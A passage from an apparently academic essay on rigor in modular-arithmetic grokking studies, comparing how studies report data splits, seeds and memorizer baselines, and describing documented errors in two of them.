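| Study | Task and training fraction | Splits | Training seeds | Score of a memorizer that ignores order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Four operations modulo 97, 50% | One | 5 | 50% for addition and multiplication, at most about 1% for the others |
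| Opus and Lu | Addition modulo 113; 25%, 30% and 40% | One per fraction | 16 per fraction | 25%, 30% and 40% |
| Truong | Addition modulo 97, 50% | One | 15, each with two weight decays | 50% |
| *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic via Position Curriculum* | Addition modulo 97 as text, 50% | Three | 3, tied to the splits | 50% |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | Addition modulo 113, "first 30%" | Shuffling not stated | 5 | About 30% |

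The first four studies report enough about their splits to rule out exact repeats, but none varies the split independently of the training seed.

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* and *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* use the same split for every run. This can be a good choice when a study compares methods, because no method gets an easier set of pairs than the others. But a method might still perform better only on that split. Repeating the whole comparison on several shared splits would reduce this risk.

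### Is it worth the trouble?

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that a full evaluation on their five dimensions could require too many resources for large studies. Small input spaces make this less of a problem. Most items in the standard require only counting, and the rest require more runs of networks that take little compute to train. Opus and Lu trained 64 networks, including 16 random-label controls, in about 3.4 hours on one desktop computer. Repeating Zhang and colleagues' 48-layer transformers on four splits would take far more compute, but they also trained a two-layer version that could be used for that check.

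The researcher's time is a more serious constraint, because someone has to choose a sensible structured split, design the controls and interpret the results. A theoretical paper that uses modular addition only as an illustration may not need all of that, but it should still describe the split and the overlap, because other researchers may copy the set-up.

Passing a checklist can also give a false sense of rigor, as Lan and colleagues warn. Lin and Liu expect some authors to write empty statements of their assumptions, and they want reviewers to look for real tests instead of just checking that the section exists.

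Two of the best-documented studies above show that the concern is justified. Zhang and colleagues specify nearly every detail of training but give conflicting accounts of which layers matter. They report in the main text that skipping the attention heads in layers 0 to 15 or 32 to 47 ruins the network's accuracy, but in the appendix they report that roughly layers 4 to 44 contribute almost nothing.

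Opus and Lu compared two networks using a program that reordered the neurons of one to match the other. The program moved the weights but not the biases (constants added in each layer), which changed what the network computed. Their control, which scrambled a network and then restored it, still passed because both steps used the same faulty code and the errors canceled. They found the fault in a later audit and declared their main comparison invalid.

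No reporting checklist would reliably have prevented these mistakes. The best way to keep researchers from complying in name only is to ask for numbers that readers can check. Readers can recalculate a memorizer's score from the modulus and training fraction, or rebuild a split from its rule and seed, but they would find it much harder to verify a general assurance that the researchers checked for leakage.

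Some researchers may also object that it is too early to set standards in a young and fast-moving field. Lan and colleagues reply that early guidelines can stay minimal and change with experience, and that common techniques will outlast individual papers. The objection is even weaker for modular addition, because researchers have trained networks on it in much the same way since 2022.

Claims about these toy models matter, even though nobody needs a neural network to add numbers modulo 113, because researchers use such networks to test interpretability methods before applying them to larger models. Lan and colleagues recommend checking that a method recovers a known mechanism, where one exists, before relying on the method for an opaque model. That test is only as reliable as the evidence for the known mechanism. If a network thought to compute addition has partly memorized the addition table,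 a method that correctly finds stored answers could be marked wrong.

A method that passes a test on a small algorithmic task may still offer no advantage on larger models. Bushnaq and colleagues' method, which rewrites a network's activations in terms of features that interact as little as possible, isolated relevant features in a modular addition network. But on two language models, it found features no easier to interpret than those from a standard technique.
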